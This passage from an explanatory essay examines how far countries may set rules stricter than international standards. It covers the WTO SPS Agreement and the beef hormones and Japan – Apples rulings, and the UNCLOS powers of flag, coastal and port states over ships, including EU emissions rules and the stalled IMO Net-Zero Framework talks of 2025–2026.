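If the country adopts 0.5, it can rely on the work behind the Codex limit. The WTO secretariat's guide notes that many developing countries adopt international standards to avoid spending scarce resources on repeating the experts' work. The presumption covers the limit but not how officials enforce it, so the country still may not subject imported fruit to slower or costlier checks than domestic fruit.

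If the country sets its limit at 1.0, the toddler's dose is double what the Codex advisers accept. The country loses the presumption, but a complaint from abroad is unlikely because every foreign grower who meets the Codex limit also meets the country's limit. The main pressure comes from export markets, since farmers who use the full allowance cannot sell their fruit where the limit is 0.5.

### Explanations without lawsuits

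Most disagreements over such rules never reach a panel. Lam (2026), in *Backtracking Under Scrutiny*, counts 113 requests for formal consultations under the SPS and TBT agreements and only 24 rulings. Between 2010 and 2024, however, governments modified 3,434 of the 50,599 draft rules they had notified under the two agreements, or about one in fifteen. They were more likely to do so when they had attached very little evidence or a great deal of it. Lam argues that other governments read thin evidence as a sign of protectionism, while a huge file gives them more to dispute. Lam measures evidence in pages, which does not measure its quality, and modifying a rule does not always weaken it.

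Governments can also raise a concern in the WTO's SPS committee. They raised 78 at its November 2026 meeting, five of which had not come up before, including one about new EU limits for certain pesticides. According to the WTO (2026), members have reported 401 of the 640 concerns raised since 1995 as resolved or partly resolved. Defenders of the agreement think the duty to justify should work this way, with the stricter country explaining its rule and adjusting it if its partners don't accept the explanation.

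### Whether the evidence test caps safety

Defenders of the SPS Agreement argue that it does not cap safety. Stanton stresses that neither the WTO nor any other international body sets a country's level of protection. WTO judges have accepted that a country may even aim for zero risk. The Codex limits also include safety margins and are stricter than many national limits, including some in the United States. On this view, a government can always set stricter rules if it has evidence of danger, but doing so without evidence may make food more expensive without making it safer. Some defenders add that requiring this evidence improves democratic decisions, because voters and legislators choose better when they know how large a risk is and what it would cost to reduce it.

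Critics reply that the right to choose a level of protection is worth little if the measure needed to reach it fails the evidence test. In the pesticide example, suppose the study on young animals did not exist. The country's voters could still want a margin of 400, and in principle they could choose it. But the risk assessment would have to identify a potential for harm at doses between 0.005 and 0.02, where no experiment has found any. If it could not, the country could keep its goal but would have to admit fruit that did not meet it.

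Sykes finds the same problem in the dispute over hormones in beef. The European ban seems to have arisen from a genuine health concern, since it followed widely publicised reactions to meat from treated cattle, such as breast development in young children. One scientist told the WTO panel that, of every million women, 110,000 would get breast cancer, and that one of those cases would come from eating hormone-treated meat. The judges found this opinion insufficient because it did not rest on the scientist's own studies of residues in such meat. But it is hard to see what study could have satisfied them, because chance alone would typically move the number of cases among a million women by about 300 in either direction, making one extra case undetectable.

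Sykes does not think a weaker evidence test would solve the problem. If one expert's opinion were enough, any determined government could find a consultant to supply it, and protectionists would pass as easily as honest regulators. A stricter duty of consistency would not replace the evidence test either, because governments can usually offer a plausible reason for regulating one hazard and ignoring another, and probably no country could meet a serious version of the duty. In the United States, for example, the cost per life saved varies hugely from one safety rule to the next. Sykes concludes that, where the science is seriously uncertain, the WTO must either defer to national judgments or override some countries' decisions about how much risk to accept.

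This criticism is strongest for small risks and new ones. A country can pass the test when a danger is well documented, and it is fair to expect a study when a cheap one would settle the matter. Sykes also accepts that the hormone ban might fail a careful comparison of costs and benefits, so a test that blocks such rules need not be bad policy. But the test still limits how much safety a country can choose. Article 5.7 only partly solves this problem, because it is designed for countries that are waiting for better evidence. A country facing a risk too small for any feasible study to detect could search indefinitely without finding the evidence it needs.

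## The case for limits that depend on a state's role

In shipping, a country's freedom to set rules stricter than an international standard depends more on its relation to the ship than on its evidence for those rules. A tanker can fly the flag of one country, sail past the coast of a second and unload in a third, and each country has different powers over it.

International Maritime Organization (IMO) rules are minimum standards, as people often call them, only for the flag state. Under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, the same rules limit what a coastal state may demand of a passing ship. For a port state, whose port the ship enters, they are normally neither a floor nor a ceiling.

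Governments adopted the convention in 1982, and it had 168 parties by June 2021, including the European Union. The United States is not a party, but *Vessel-Source Pollution* (Ringbom, 2023) reports that it has consistently accepted the provisions on pollution from ships as customary law, which binds states without a treaty.

### What "generally accepted" means

The convention refers to "generally accepted international rules or standards" instead of listing hull designs or safety equipment, and it does not define the phrase. In practice, these are rules that governments have made through the IMO or at a diplomatic conference, and that states have accepted widely enough to make them the common standard for shipping.

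Nobody has settled how widely a rule must be accepted to qualify. In a written statement to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, which hears disputes under the convention, the IMO acknowledged that there are no definitive criteria and that it has no role in deciding which of its rules qualify. It suggested using as indicators the number of states that have joined the treaty containing the rule and the share of the world's shipping tonnage those states register.

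A set of rules can look much less widely accepted when measured by the number of states that have accepted it than by those states' share of world shipping tonnage. MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, has separate annexes for different pollutants. By Ringbom's figures for June 2021, 160 states with 99% of world tonnage had accepted the annex on oil. Only 100 states had accepted Annex VI, on air pollution, but they registered 97% of the tonnage.

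A generally accepted treaty rule can bind a country that never joined the treaty. The US National Academies reasoned in 1995 that any country that had ratified the law of the sea convention could be expected to comply with MARPOL's annex on garbage, even if it had not accepted that annex.

The rules can also change without a new round of ratifications. An amendment to MARPOL's technical annexes normally takes effect after a set period unless it is opposed by a third of the parties, or by parties that register at least half the world's tonnage. When the IMO tightens a rule in this way and states generally accept it, the floor for flag states and the ceiling for coastal states rise together. If the IMO leaves a rule weak, a worried coastal state cannot demand more. The tonnage test gives the countries with the biggest registers a large say in how much coastal states may demand.

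### A floor for flag states

Under Article 211(2), a flag state's laws on pollution from its ships must "at least have the same effect" as the generally accepted rules. The words "at least" make this a floor, so a flag state can set stricter rules without having to justify them. For safety, Article 94(5) requires flag states to "conform to" generally accepted regulations. That article lacks the words "at least", but a ship with more lifeboats than the minimum still conforms to the regulations.

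A flag state must also enforce the rules wherever its ships are. Article 217 requires it to inspect its ships periodically, keep those that don't comply from sailing, and set penalties severe enough to deter violations. Flags of convenience make this duty hard to rely on. Ringbom notes that few ships visit the waters of their flag state, and says distrust of flag states has caused much of the pressure to give coastal and port states wider powers.

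The floor is weaker for air pollution. Article 212 only requires states to take internationally agreed rules "into account" when they regulate it. A flag state that has accepted MARPOL's Annex VI must follow that annex anyway, but the weaker requirement could matter for states that have not accepted it.

### A ceiling for coastal states

Ships of every country have a right of innocent passage through the territorial sea, the belt of water up to 12 nautical miles wide along a coast. Passage is innocent if it does not harm the coastal state's peace, good order or security. The coastal state may still regulate much of what a passing ship does. It can designate sea lanes, require tankers to stay in them, and ban discharges that IMO rules permit.

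The coastal state has much less power over the ship itself. Under Article 21(2), its laws can regulate the design, construction, manning or equipment of foreign ships only if they give effect to generally accepted international rules or standards.

The reason is that a ship takes its hull and crew past every coast on its route. Suppose it passes k countries and each sets its own construction rule, with stringency n₁, n₂, … nₖ. The ship would have to meet the strictest of them:

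required stringency = max(n₁, n₂, … nₖ)

Without a ceiling on national rules, one strict country on a busy route could decide how shipyards build much of the world's fleet. Some ships might also have no lawful route at all. If one country required the chief engineer to hold its own licence and the next required a different one, few ships could pass both. With the ceiling, no country along the route can require more of passing ships than the international standard does.

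A coastal state that turned away passing ships would also lose little from its own rule, because the cargo is usually bound for another country. Food exporters make a similar complaint about import rules written by governments they cannot vote out, but an importing country at least gives up some of the food it would have bought.

Coastal states also have a strong complaint, because they bear the risk of an accident without benefiting from the trade. The tanker Prestige, which sank off Spain in 2002 and polluted its coast, was carrying fuel oil from the Baltic towards Asia and was not due to call at a Spanish port. Spain and France responded by ordering older single-hull tankers carrying heavy oil to leave waters within 200 nautical miles of their coasts, and lawyers disputed whether the convention allowed this.

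Those waters, beyond the territorial sea, are a country's exclusive economic zone. There the ceiling covers discharges as well as ship design, because under Article 211(5) a coastal state's pollution laws for foreign ships must conform to the generally accepted rules. The convention allows two main exceptions:

- Under Article 211(6), a coastal state can ask the IMO for special rules in a clearly defined area where the ordinary ones are inadequate. It must submit scientific and technical evidence, and the IMO has 12 months to decide. New rules cannot apply to foreign ships until 15 months after the request, and the state still may not set its own design or equipment standards.
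- Under Article 234, a state can make its own pollution rules for areas that ice covers for most of the year. It needs no approval from the IMO, but the rules must treat all ships alike, and must have due regard to navigation and to protecting the sea on the best available scientific evidence.

A coastal state that wants special protection for part of its economic zone faces a conditional ceiling, tighter than the one the SPS Agreement creates for food. It has to persuade the IMO before it acts, whereas a government that wants a stricter residue limit can adopt it and defend it later if another country complains.

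### Wider powers for port states

A ship sailing past a coast may have no other route to its destination, whereas a ship that enters a port has chosen to do business in that country. Ports are part of a state's internal waters, which the law treats much like its land, and Ringbom explains that ships have no general right to enter foreign ports. Because a state may refuse entry, it may also attach conditions to it.

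The convention sets few limits on what those conditions can be. Article 211(3) requires a port state with its own anti-pollution conditions to publicise them and send them to the IMO, but not to justify them scientifically or get the IMO's consent. A port state may not discriminate between ships of different countries, and Ringbom adds that general principles of law forbid it to abuse its rights or enforce its rules disproportionately.

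According to Ringbom, port states keep the right to set additional requirements for a ship's fixed features unless international rules specifically exclude such requirements. Some treaties confirm this right. The conventions on ballast water and anti-fouling paint, for example, expressly let their parties take stricter measures. An appeal court in New Zealand has taken a narrower view of port powers, but Ringbom regards such judgments as occasional exceptions.

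Rules on a ship's conduct are harder to justify than rules on its fixed features. A tanker with the wrong hull still has it when it reaches port, so the violation takes place on the port state's territory, but a tanker that broke a speed limit in mid-ocean may be doing nothing wrong by the time it docks. Australia's law on the Great Barrier Reef deals with this problem by defining the offence as entering an Australian port after sailing through the compulsory pilotage area without a pilot.

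Port states also help enforce the minimum standards that flag states are supposed to maintain. The National Academies called the convention's detailed treatment of port enforcement powers an important advance. A port state may take action over discharges that broke international rules, even if they happened on the high seas. If it finds a ship so unseaworthy that it threatens the marine environment, the port state must, as far as practicable, stop the ship from leaving except to go to a repair yard. Parties to MARPOL also apply its standards to visiting ships from countries outside the treaty, so an owner gains little by registering a ship in one of those countries.

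### One tanker on one voyage

Suppose the generally accepted rule requires tankers to have a 2-metre gap between their inner and outer hulls. A tanker registered in a lenient state, L, sails past the coast of C, which has rich fishing grounds, and is due to unload in P.

| State | Gap it would like | What it may require of this tanker |
|---|---|---|
| L, the flag state | 1 metre | 2 metres or more |
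| C, the coastal state | 3 metres | No more than 2 metres |
| P, the port state | 2.5 metres | 2.5 metres, unless a treaty excludes stricter rules |

L would prefer to attract shipowners with a cheaper requirement, but it has to insist on 2 metres. The owner builds to exactly that.

In C's territorial sea, C's officials can keep the tanker in a designated lane and forbid it to discharge oily water. If they have clear grounds to believe it has broken C's pollution laws during its passage, they can inspect it. They cannot turn it back for having a 2-metre gap or charge it for passing.

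P can refuse to let the tanker unload if it has published the 2.5-metre rule, notified the IMO and applied the rule to ships of every flag. It does not have to give the owner a study showing that the extra half-metre prevents spills. The owner can sell the oil elsewhere or send a different ship. An owner who wants to trade with P regularly will order tankers with wider gaps, which will also make C somewhat safer, even though C had no power to make the rule itself.

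If the same tanker were bound for a port in C, C could require the full 3 metres. Under Article 25(2), C could stop the ship in the territorial sea before it broke the entry condition. C's powers over the ship therefore depend on where the ship is going. If C and P had identical entry rules, C could also ask the captain of a passing tanker whether the ship was bound for P and met P's requirements.

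L might also wrongly certify that a ship has a gap of 2 metres when it has only 1. Other states normally have to accept a flag state's certificates, but P's inspectors can examine the ship itself if they have clear grounds to think that its condition does not match its certificates.

### The American double-hull law

The United States used its power over its ports this way after the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 required tankers trading with American ports to have double hulls, so that a collision or grounding could break the outer hull without releasing the oil. International rules did not yet require this. In 1992 governments amended MARPOL to require double hulls, or an equally protective design, on new tankers around the world.

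The EU later did something similar with the timetable for double-hull tankers. After the tanker Erika sank in 1999 and the Prestige in 2002, the EU adopted MARPOL's double-hull standards but made them apply sooner.

Ringbom argues that the possibility of such laws matters even when nobody passes one. The IMO wants to keep shipping standards uniform, so it listens carefully to governments that might otherwise act alone. But the threat to act alone is credible only from a large market. Ringbom observes that the states and regions that set their own rules have usually been big ones, since shipowners can avoid a small country's port by unloading in a neighboring country. Control over access to their ports therefore gives the United States and the EU an influence over the common standard that most coastal states lack.

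### Europe's charges on ship emissions

The EU now uses its ports to regulate greenhouse gases from ships. Its emissions trading system, which has covered shipping since January 2024, requires the operators of large ships to hand over one allowance for each tonne of emissions. They pay for all emissions from a voyage between two EU ports, and for half of those from a voyage between an EU port and a port outside the EU.

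If a tanker emits 2,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide on its way to Rotterdam from outside the EU, its operator needs 1,000 allowances. At an assumed price of €80 each, they cost €80,000. The operator needs no allowances if the tanker only passes Rotterdam on its way to a port outside the EU.

A second law, FuelEU Maritime, limits the greenhouse gases that a ship emits for each unit of energy it uses. In 2025 the limit was 2% below the 2020 average, and it falls to 80% below that average in 2050. Both laws apply to ships of any flag, and EU countries can refuse entry to ships that persistently fail to comply.

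Ships could also stop briefly at a port just outside the EU to shorten the part of the voyage that counts. The trading system therefore disregards container ships' stops to transfer cargo at certain nearby ports, including Tanger Med in Morocco.

These EU rules extend a port state's power further than a double-hull law does. A ship on a long voyage produces most of its emissions on the high seas, where its flag state in principle has exclusive jurisdiction over it. In the 2019 Norstar case, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that other states may not extend their laws to a foreign ship's lawful activities there. A shipowner could argue that the EU is doing exactly this. Ringbom thinks that the ruling went too far and that most academics who have studied the question take a narrower view of flag states' exclusive powers. He also thinks it is easier to justify refusing a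 ship entry or services than fining it for what it did at sea.

The closest European precedent favours the EU. In 2011 its Court of Justice upheld a law charging airlines for the emissions of whole flights to and from European airports. But other governments objected so strongly that the EU suspended the charge for most flights to and from other continents.

### The IMO's attempt at a global measure

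The IMO has been negotiating its own scheme, the Net-Zero Framework, as an amendment to MARPOL's Annex VI. Like the EU's rules, the framework would limit emissions per unit of energy. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes two levels of target for 2028 to 2035. A ship that missed these targets would have to buy "remedial units", priced according to how far it fell short. The money would go into a fund that would, among other things, help developing countries clean up their shipping.

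Governments approved the draft in April 2025 by 63 votes to 16, according to Green Award's *MEPC 83* (2025). They were due to adopt it that October, and the rules would have entered into force by March 2027. Instead, after a campaign by the United States and Saudi Arabia, they voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year.

For a while the framework seemed to be recovering. Nearly 100 delegations spoke about it at the next session of the IMO's environment committee, in spring 2026. According to the IMO's *Marine Environment Protection Committee “back on track” towards consensus* (2026), members set up a working group to settle their differences and provisionally chose 4 December for the extraordinary session that could adopt the rules.

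The working group ended without an agreed text. Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026) reports that several delegations had raised a new objection, that Annex VI cannot contain any mandatory payments. On 30 November, the IMO reassigned the day reserved for the vote to the ordinary committee meeting.

That meeting closed on 4 December 2026 without adopting anything. Its main product was a three-page outline of a new package. The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, told members the outline was "not agreed text", according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027* (2026). The outline starts with a single set of targets and later splits it into two levels, but does not specify when the split would happen or how strict either level would be. It also contains an option for companies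 to invest in clean shipping projects instead of paying into the fund. Carbon Brief points out that if those investments made a profit, companies could gain financially from missing their targets.

The United States led the opposition to the framework alongside Saudi Arabia and other oil producers. The Maritime Executive, citing the Financial Times, reports that the chair of the US Federal Maritime Commission threatened sanctions on ships and cargo from countries that supported it. Some large flag states also opposed it. But the World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) attributes the failure to a handful of countries and says that most countries backed the core design, including the two levels of target and the fund.

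Dominguez defended the decision not to force a vote. He thought that a divided membership would find it harder to agree afterwards on guidelines, verification and certification (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). This is a reasonable worry about a rule that flag states would have to enforce on their own ships. But keeping members united has so far meant a weaker proposal and a delay of two years or more.

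Under the current plan, members will discuss the new text in April 2027, and the extraordinary session could resume that October. The rules would enter into force in 2029, and ships would have to comply from the start of 2030.

### Whether EU law would give way

If the IMO adopted a global measure, flag states that accepted it would have to apply it to their ships, so for them it would be a floor. On Ringbom's account of port powers, the EU could still charge ships more at its ports unless the treaty excluded additional national or regional measures. Shipowners who don't want to pay twice have an obvious interest in getting that exclusion into the treaty.

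A global carbon price for shipping would not automatically replace EU law either. Under terms adopted in 2023, the European Commission must review the trading system within 18 months after the IMO adopts such a price, and before the price takes effect. It must consider whether the global measure is ambitious enough to meet the goals of the Paris climate agreement, and how the two systems would work together. It may then propose changes, but the European Parliament and member governments would have to pass them. FuelEU Maritime has a similar review clause, which also mentions the need to avoid regulating the same emissions twice.

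A country can choose to fall back to the common standard. In 2001 Australia began requiring ships to exchange their ballast water on the high seas before entering its ports, and in 2015 it aligned the rule with the international ones developed since then. The EU would have more to give up if the IMO's scheme were much weaker than its own, and each concession made at the IMO to win over opponents gives the Commission another reason to keep the European rules.

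Delay at the IMO could make the European rules stricter. If the IMO has not adopted a global carbon price by 2028, the Commission must report on whether ships should pay for more than half of their emissions on voyages between the EU and the rest of the world. If the IMO adopted the framework in October 2027, it would be just in time to avoid that report, but it has already missed two adoption dates.

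## How much room WTO rulings leave for stricter rules

The wording of the SPS Agreement does not settle how much evidence a country needs for a food rule stricter than the Codex standard, or which side has to produce evidence first, so WTO judges have had to decide both points. A panel, normally of three people, hears a dispute first. Until 2019, either side could appeal on points of law to the Appellate Body. Three of its seven members heard each case. The Appellate Body's leading decision on stricter rules came in January 1998, in the dispute over hormones in beef.

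### The ban and the Codex standards

The dispute concerned six hormones that make cattle grow faster. Oestradiol, progesterone and testosterone occur naturally, while trenbolone acetate, zeranol and melengestrol acetate (MGA) are synthetic. According to the WTO's appeal report, *EC Measures Concerning Meat and Meat Products (Hormones)* (1998), what is now the EU restricted such substances in 1981. At first it let member states keep permitting the five hormones other than MGA until it had studied their effects, and four or five states allowed some of them. In 1988 it ended this exception and banned growth hormones throughout its territory, in both domestic and imported meat. Vets could still use the natural ones to treat animals.

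In 1995, after a close vote, Codex adopted standards for all of these hormones except MGA. The standards allowed farmers to use the hormones to promote growth if they followed good veterinary practice. The EU's rule was stricter because it allowed no residues from such use.

The United States and Canada complained, and in August 1997 the panel ruled against the EU on three grounds. It found that the ban was not based on a risk assessment (Article 5.1), that it departed from the Codex standards without justification (Article 3.1), and that the EU treated comparable risks inconsistently in a way that restricted trade (Article 5.5). The Appellate Body upheld the first finding and reversed the other two. The EU still lost, but the Appellate Body's reasoning left other countries much more freedom than the panel's would have.

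### "Based on" and "conform to"

Article 3.1 requires members to base their measures on international standards, and Article 3.2 presumes that measures conforming to those standards are consistent with the agreement. The panel decided that "based on" and "conform to" meant the same thing. On its reading, a national rule was "based on" a Codex standard only if it gave the same level of protection. A country that allowed 0.1 milligrams of a pesticide where Codex allowed 0.5 would have broken the general rule and had to prove that it qualified for an exception.

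Two of the Appellate Body's three reasons for rejecting this concerned wording. First, in ordinary English, a thing can be based on another without complying with it, as when a country copies some parts of a standard and leaves out others. Second, the drafters used the two phrases in different places, sometimes within one article, and the judges presumed that this was deliberate. Canada suggested that the difference was accidental but did not persuade them.

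The third reason matters most for whether standards act as floors or ceilings. The treaty describes harmonisation as a future goal, and Codex adopts its standards as recommendations. Requiring every member to conform to them immediately would have made them binding. The judges would not assume that sovereign states had accepted so heavy a duty without much clearer language.

They did not say how far a national rule can depart from a standard and still be based on it. The panel thought the level of protection must be the same, but they wrote that this was a matter for another case.

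### Three options, and who has to prove what

The WTO judges then set out what a member may do when an international standard exists.

| Option | What the country does | Its position in a dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Conform to the standard (Article 3.2) | Adopts it completely | The measure counts as lawful unless the challenger rebuts the presumption |
| Base a measure on the standard (Article 3.1) | Adopts some of its elements | No presumption, but the challenger must still make its case |
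| Choose a different level of protection (Article 3.3) | Sets a higher level and adopts a measure that need not be based on the standard | No presumption; the challenger must make its case, and the country needs a risk assessment |

The panel had treated the third option as an exception to the first two, but the Appellate Body called it an "autonomous right". The distinction matters in practice because a government that relies on an exception commonly has to prove that it qualifies. The panel had therefore asked the EU to justify its ban once the complainants had shown that a Codex standard existed and that the ban was not based on it.

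Under the 1998 ruling, a country challenging a rule stricter than the international standard must first make a prima facie case, meaning one strong enough to win if the other side gave no answer. The defending country has to respond only after that. The judges thought that placing a special burden of proof on every country that departed from a standard would often amount to a penalty.

The challenger's burden of proof protects stricter rules less than it seems to. An exporting country can demand an explanation of the rule under Article 5.8 before it starts a case, and the judges noted that the answer may help it meet its burden. If the explanation reveals no risk assessment, the challenger already has much of what it needs to prove its case. In the hormones dispute, the Appellate Body found that the United States and Canada had made a prima facie case about five of the hormones, even though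 the panel had not asked them to.

The right to choose more protection also comes with conditions. The EU argued that it did not need a risk assessment because it had a "scientific justification" under Article 3.3. The judges held that Article 3.3 requires a risk assessment for both of its grounds for stricter rules. They conceded that this made the difference between the two grounds "more apparent than real", and attributed this to the article's drafting.

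A country may set stricter rules than Codex standards without asking permission, but whichever ground it relies on, it must base them on a risk assessment under Article 5.1 of the SPS Agreement. Much then depends on what the judges accept as a risk assessment.

### What a risk assessment must contain

The Appellate Body left more room for stricter rules than the panel had. The panel had read the "potential" for harm in the treaty's definition as "probability", and had dismissed one scientist's estimate of a risk of up to one in a million because it was not, in the panel's phrase, a scientifically identified risk. The Appellate Body held that "potential" means possibility and that the agreement does not require a risk to reach a minimum size.

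A footnote in the WTO report applies the scientist's estimate of one in a million to the EU's 1995 population of 371 million, which means up to 371 people might get cancer. That figure is too high because the estimate concerned only breast cancer in women, so about half the number would be closer. But a government may reasonably want to prevent even 185 cancers, and the agreement does not forbid it from trying.

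A purely theoretical doubt about safety does not justify a stricter rule. Science can never show with certainty that a substance will not harm anyone, so if this doubt were enough, a government could ban anything. The risk must be ascertainable, though it need not be quantified.

Governments may also use evidence from outside the laboratory. The panel had refused to consider the risk that farmers might misuse hormones and inspectors might fail to notice, because it saw these as matters of "risk management" rather than science. The Appellate Body pointed out that the agreement never uses that term. A government may assess the risk "in the real world where people live and work and die", which includes the chance that people will break the rules. This gives regulators considerable freedom, because many products are safe only when people use them as directed.

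Two more findings help countries with few scientists or old laws. A member may rely on a risk assessment by another country or an international organisation. It also does not have to show that its officials read the science before they acted, a requirement the panel had imposed. The judges looked for an objective relationship between the measure and the assessment, regardless of when the evidence appeared. The results of the assessment must "sufficiently warrant" the measure, meaning that they reasonably support it.

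The assessment may also set out a minority opinion. The judges wrote that governments usually follow mainstream science, but that responsible ones sometimes act in good faith on a divergent view from qualified and respected sources. They thought this especially understandable when a risk is life-threatening and seems imminent.

### Why the EU still lost

The best assessments the EU submitted contradicted its ban. They were a 1982 report by its own scientific committees and evaluations by the Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA), which advises Codex on hormone residues. These concluded that the five hormones were safe as growth promoters, in most cases provided farmers followed good practice.

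Other studies showed a danger of cancer, but they dealt with hormones in general, and none examined residues in meat from cattle treated with hormones for growth. The judges also thought the single opinion that estimated the risk from such residues could not outweigh the specific studies that reached the opposite conclusion.

There was almost no evidence on MGA. The United States and Canada had material on it but withheld it as confidential and commercially sensitive. The EU argued that research on progesterone and similar hormones should count because MGA imitates progesterone, but it had no study showing how alike they were. The EU lost on this hormone too, which is an uncomfortable result because it lost for lack of evidence that the complainants held.

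The EU's most promising argument concerned misuse. The safety findings assumed good veterinary practice, so they provided little evidence of what happened without it, and scandals over smuggled veterinary drugs had shown that some European farmers ignored the rules. The Appellate Body accepted that a government could ban a substance because of the risk of misuse, but the EU had not assessed that risk. One paper from a 1995 conference offered a framework for analysing abuse but did not investigate what happened on American or Canadian farms or at European borders. A committee of the European Parliament had heard evidence on the subject, but the EU did not give the panel the original material.

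The EU also invoked the precautionary principle, the idea that governments may act against serious harm before they have full proof. The judges declined to decide whether this had become a general rule of international law. They held that the principle could not override the duty to base measures on a risk assessment, although it is reflected in Article 5.7, which covers provisional measures. The EU had told the panel that it was not relying on Article 5.7.

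These failures are of two kinds. The EU had the means to study misuse, and it is reasonable to expect such a study from a government that shuts out other countries' exports. But as Sykes argued, hardly any study of the population could have detected the extra cancers.

The reversal on Article 5.5 makes the outcome harder to defend, because the ban failed an evidence test meant to expose protectionism even though the Appellate Body did not think the ban was protectionist. The panel had suspected protectionism, partly because Europe had a beef surplus and partly because the EU allowed unlimited residues of carbadox and olaquindox, two growth-promoting drugs given to pigs. The Appellate Body saw no disguised restriction on trade, since European farmers could not use the hormones either and the record contained evidence of deep public anxiety about cancer and illegal drugs.

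### Sanctions and a second round

The EU had until May 1999 to comply but kept the ban. In July 1999 WTO arbitrators allowed the United States to suspend trade concessions worth $116.8 million a year, less than the $202 million it had requested, and Canada to suspend C$11.3 million. The United States imposed 100% duties on European goods such as Roquefort cheese and truffles.

The American figure came to about 31 US cents per EU resident per year. Sanctions do not make a measure lawful, and the firms that sold the cheese and truffles paid far more than the average citizen. But a large economy could bear this cost for years. A small exporting country with a few main products might give up the rule if duties targeted those products.

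Meanwhile the EU commissioned new research, and its scientific committee issued three opinions between 1999 and 2002. In 2003 the EU replaced the old ban with a permanent ban on oestradiol and provisional bans on the other five hormones, for which it now relied on Article 5.7. When the United States and Canada kept their sanctions in place, the EU brought a case against them. The appeal report is the WTO's *United States* (2008), which lawyers usually call *Continued Suspension*.

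The EU's scientists had concluded that oestradiol can damage genes and that therefore no one could set a safe threshold for it. The panel put the question to six outside experts. It sometimes followed the majority, and when the experts were divided, it adopted the opinion it found most specific and best argued. On that basis, it found that the evidence did not support the EU.

The Appellate Body held that the panel had done the wrong job. Assessing the risk is the country's task, and a panel may only review the result. It should ask whether the assessment rests on "coherent reasoning and respectable scientific evidence", in this order:

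1. What is the scientific basis for the measure?
2. Does it come from a qualified and respected source, with enough rigour to count as legitimate science, even if most scientists disagree?
3. Is the reasoning objective and coherent, and does the evidence support the conclusions?
4. Do the results sufficiently warrant the measure?

A panel can consult experts on each step, but it must not ask them whether they would have reached the same conclusion. One expert, Vincent Cogliano, told the panel that neither side had demonstrated its position on thresholds. The EU assumed there was no safe level, and the North Americans assumed there was one. The panel should have considered whether this gave the EU's view some standing among scientists, but it tried to find out which view was right.

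The 2008 report also makes it easier to regulate risks too small to measure. As in 1998, the EU had to examine the particular risk from residues in treated meat, but it did not have to separate their effects from those of hormones from other sources. It was enough to show that the added exposure was one of the factors that could contribute to the harm, and a government could extrapolate from animal tests. Under this approach, a government does not need to find one extra cancer among a million women, but it still needs scientists who can explain, with evidence, why the cancer might occur.

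The WTO judges also found that the panel had compromised its impartiality by consulting two experts with ties to JECFA, the body whose evaluations the EU was disputing. They reversed the findings against both the permanent and the provisional bans. After ten years of litigation, the EU had won its main arguments about method, but the 1998 ruling stayed in force because the judges could not decide whether the bans were lawful. The facts were too contested and the panel's analysis too flawed, so they recommended a new proceeding.

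The EU and the United States negotiated a settlement instead. In May 2009 the EU agreed to admit 20,000 tonnes of hormone-free beef a year duty-free, rising later to 45,000 tonnes, and the United States agreed to reduce its sanctions and then suspend them. Canada reached a similar deal in 2011. Australia and other exporters took up so much of the quota that in 2019 the EU reserved 35,000 tonnes of it for American beef, to be phased in over seven years. The EU kept its ban on hormone-treated beef through all of these deals, in effect by granting more market access to beef that met its rule.

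### Scarce evidence and lasting uncertainty

The EU's second attempt depended on what Article 5.7 means by insufficient evidence. The leading case is *Japan – Apples*, which the Appellate Body decided in 2003. To keep out fire blight, a bacterial disease of apple and pear trees, Japan accepted American apples only from orchards that were free of the disease, had a 500-metre buffer zone and passed three inspections a year.

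Scientists had long studied fire blight, and their work indicated that ripe apples without symptoms were very unlikely to spread it. Japan replied that some uncertainty remained despite this research. The Appellate Body held that insufficient evidence, not uncertainty, allows a country to use Article 5.7. Evidence is insufficient when there is too little of it, or its quality is too poor, for an adequate risk assessment. Japan had plenty of evidence, but that evidence did not support its rule.

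Disagreement among experts does not make the evidence insufficient either, according to the 2008 WTO report, since a country may base a permanent measure on a respected minority view. Taken together, the rulings sort the cases roughly like this:

| State of the science | What a country may do |
|---|---|
| An assessment is possible, and it supports the measure | Adopt a lasting measure under Article 5.1 |
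| An assessment is possible, but respected scientists disagree | Adopt a lasting measure under Article 5.1 if a well-reasoned minority view supports it |
| There are signs of danger but not enough evidence for an assessment | Adopt a provisional measure under Article 5.7, look for more evidence and review the measure |
| New findings cast doubt on whether an older assessment is still sound | The same, if the doubt prevents an objective assessment |
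| The only doubt is that science can never prove safety | No measure |

The fourth row came out of the dispute over the five other hormones. JECFA had assessed them all, so the panel reasoned that the evidence must once have been sufficient. The panel would accept that the evidence had become insufficient only if a "critical mass" of new evidence called the fundamentals of earlier knowledge into question. The Appellate Body thought this came close to demanding a scientific revolution. It ruled that a country needs only new evidence, from a qualified and respected source, that casts doubt on whether the existing research still permits an objective assessment. JECFA's work counts as evidence that an assessment is possible, but the other side can rebut it.

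The judges used children's hormone levels as an example. In 1994 researchers had described a test for oestradiol about 100 times as sensitive as the usual ones. Its results suggested that children's bodies produce much less of the hormone before puberty than scientists had thought. If so, a given residue in meat would add proportionally more. For illustration, if the old estimate were 10 units a day and the new one were 1, a residue of 0.1 units would add 10% to a child's natural production instead of 1%. The panel set the study aside because nobody had yet validated the test and because it covered only oestradiol, but several of the experts thought it raised a real doubt. The Appellate Body faulted the panel for asking whether the study overturned earlier knowledge.

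The judges also accepted that a country's chosen level of protection can affect how much evidence it needs. A government that wants more safety than Codex provides may have to investigate harms that JECFA never looked into. But its choice cannot decide in advance whether the evidence is sufficient, because a cautious government could then declare any amount of evidence insufficient.

These refinements leave difficulty over slow-acting harms. The judges described insufficiency of scientific evidence as "not a perennial state, but rather a transitory one". A country does not have to guarantee that its research will produce results, so an honest search that finds nothing is not in itself a breach. But the judges have not said how often a government may renew a provisional ban while the evidence remains insufficient. If a country fears a harm that might take thirty years to appear, it has no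 assurance that thirty years would count as a reasonable time for its review.

### Ceilings or wide latitude

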